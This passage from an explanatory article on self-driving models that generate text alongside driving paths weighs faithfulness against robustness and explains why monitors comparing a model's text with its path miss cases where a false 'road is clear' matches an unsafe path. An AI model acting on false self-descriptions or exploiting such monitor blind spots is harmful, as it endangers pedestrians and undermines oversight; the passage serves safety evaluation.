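Even if training did make the text control the path, the car might become less safe. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and conclude that neither Alpamayo-1.5's design nor ORION's provides both. The text in a model like Alpamayo-1.5 influences the driving, so a false "road is clear" can lead to a collision with a pedestrian. In a model like ORION, a false sentence doesn't have its intended effect, but the text can't explain the driving either.

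ORION is a poor example of robustness, though, because a harmless change in the length or wording of its text can slow the car. A planner that received no text would be a better example.

The strength of the trade-off also depends on which mistakes the text contains. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes with a hazard, a planner using only images misses 10 hazards and the text omits 30. A planner that always follows the text misses 30. One that brakes whenever either the text or the images indicate a hazard misses at most 10, and fewer if the text mentions some hazards that the image-based planner misses. However, it also brakes needlessly when the text describes a hazard that isn't there.

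Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. One way to do this would be to let the text make the car more careful but never less. "Slow down for the pedestrian" could then cause the car to brake, but "the road is clear" could never be the reason it kept going.

Their other suggestion is to detect false text before it reaches the action head. The monitors that Yu and colleagues tested don't do this, because they compare the text with the path. If a model writes that the road is clear and accelerates towards a pedestrian, its text and path match. Training a model to match its words and actions could make such monitors less useful, because in a larger share of the remaining errors the text and path would agree but both be wrong. Catching these errors requires comparing the text with the scene. Yu and colleagues' annotators did this by hand, without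 using the path, and Pinocchio does it during training.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test their proposed solutions, and Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded outputs with unedited text. The existing simulator tests could be adapted to check any of these ideas. A tester would insert the false all-clear with a pedestrian ahead and count collisions with and without the safeguard. The tester would also need to switch the text between two safe manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and check that the car's path still followed the text. A safeguard that prevented collisions by making the car ignore its text altogether would fail this second check.
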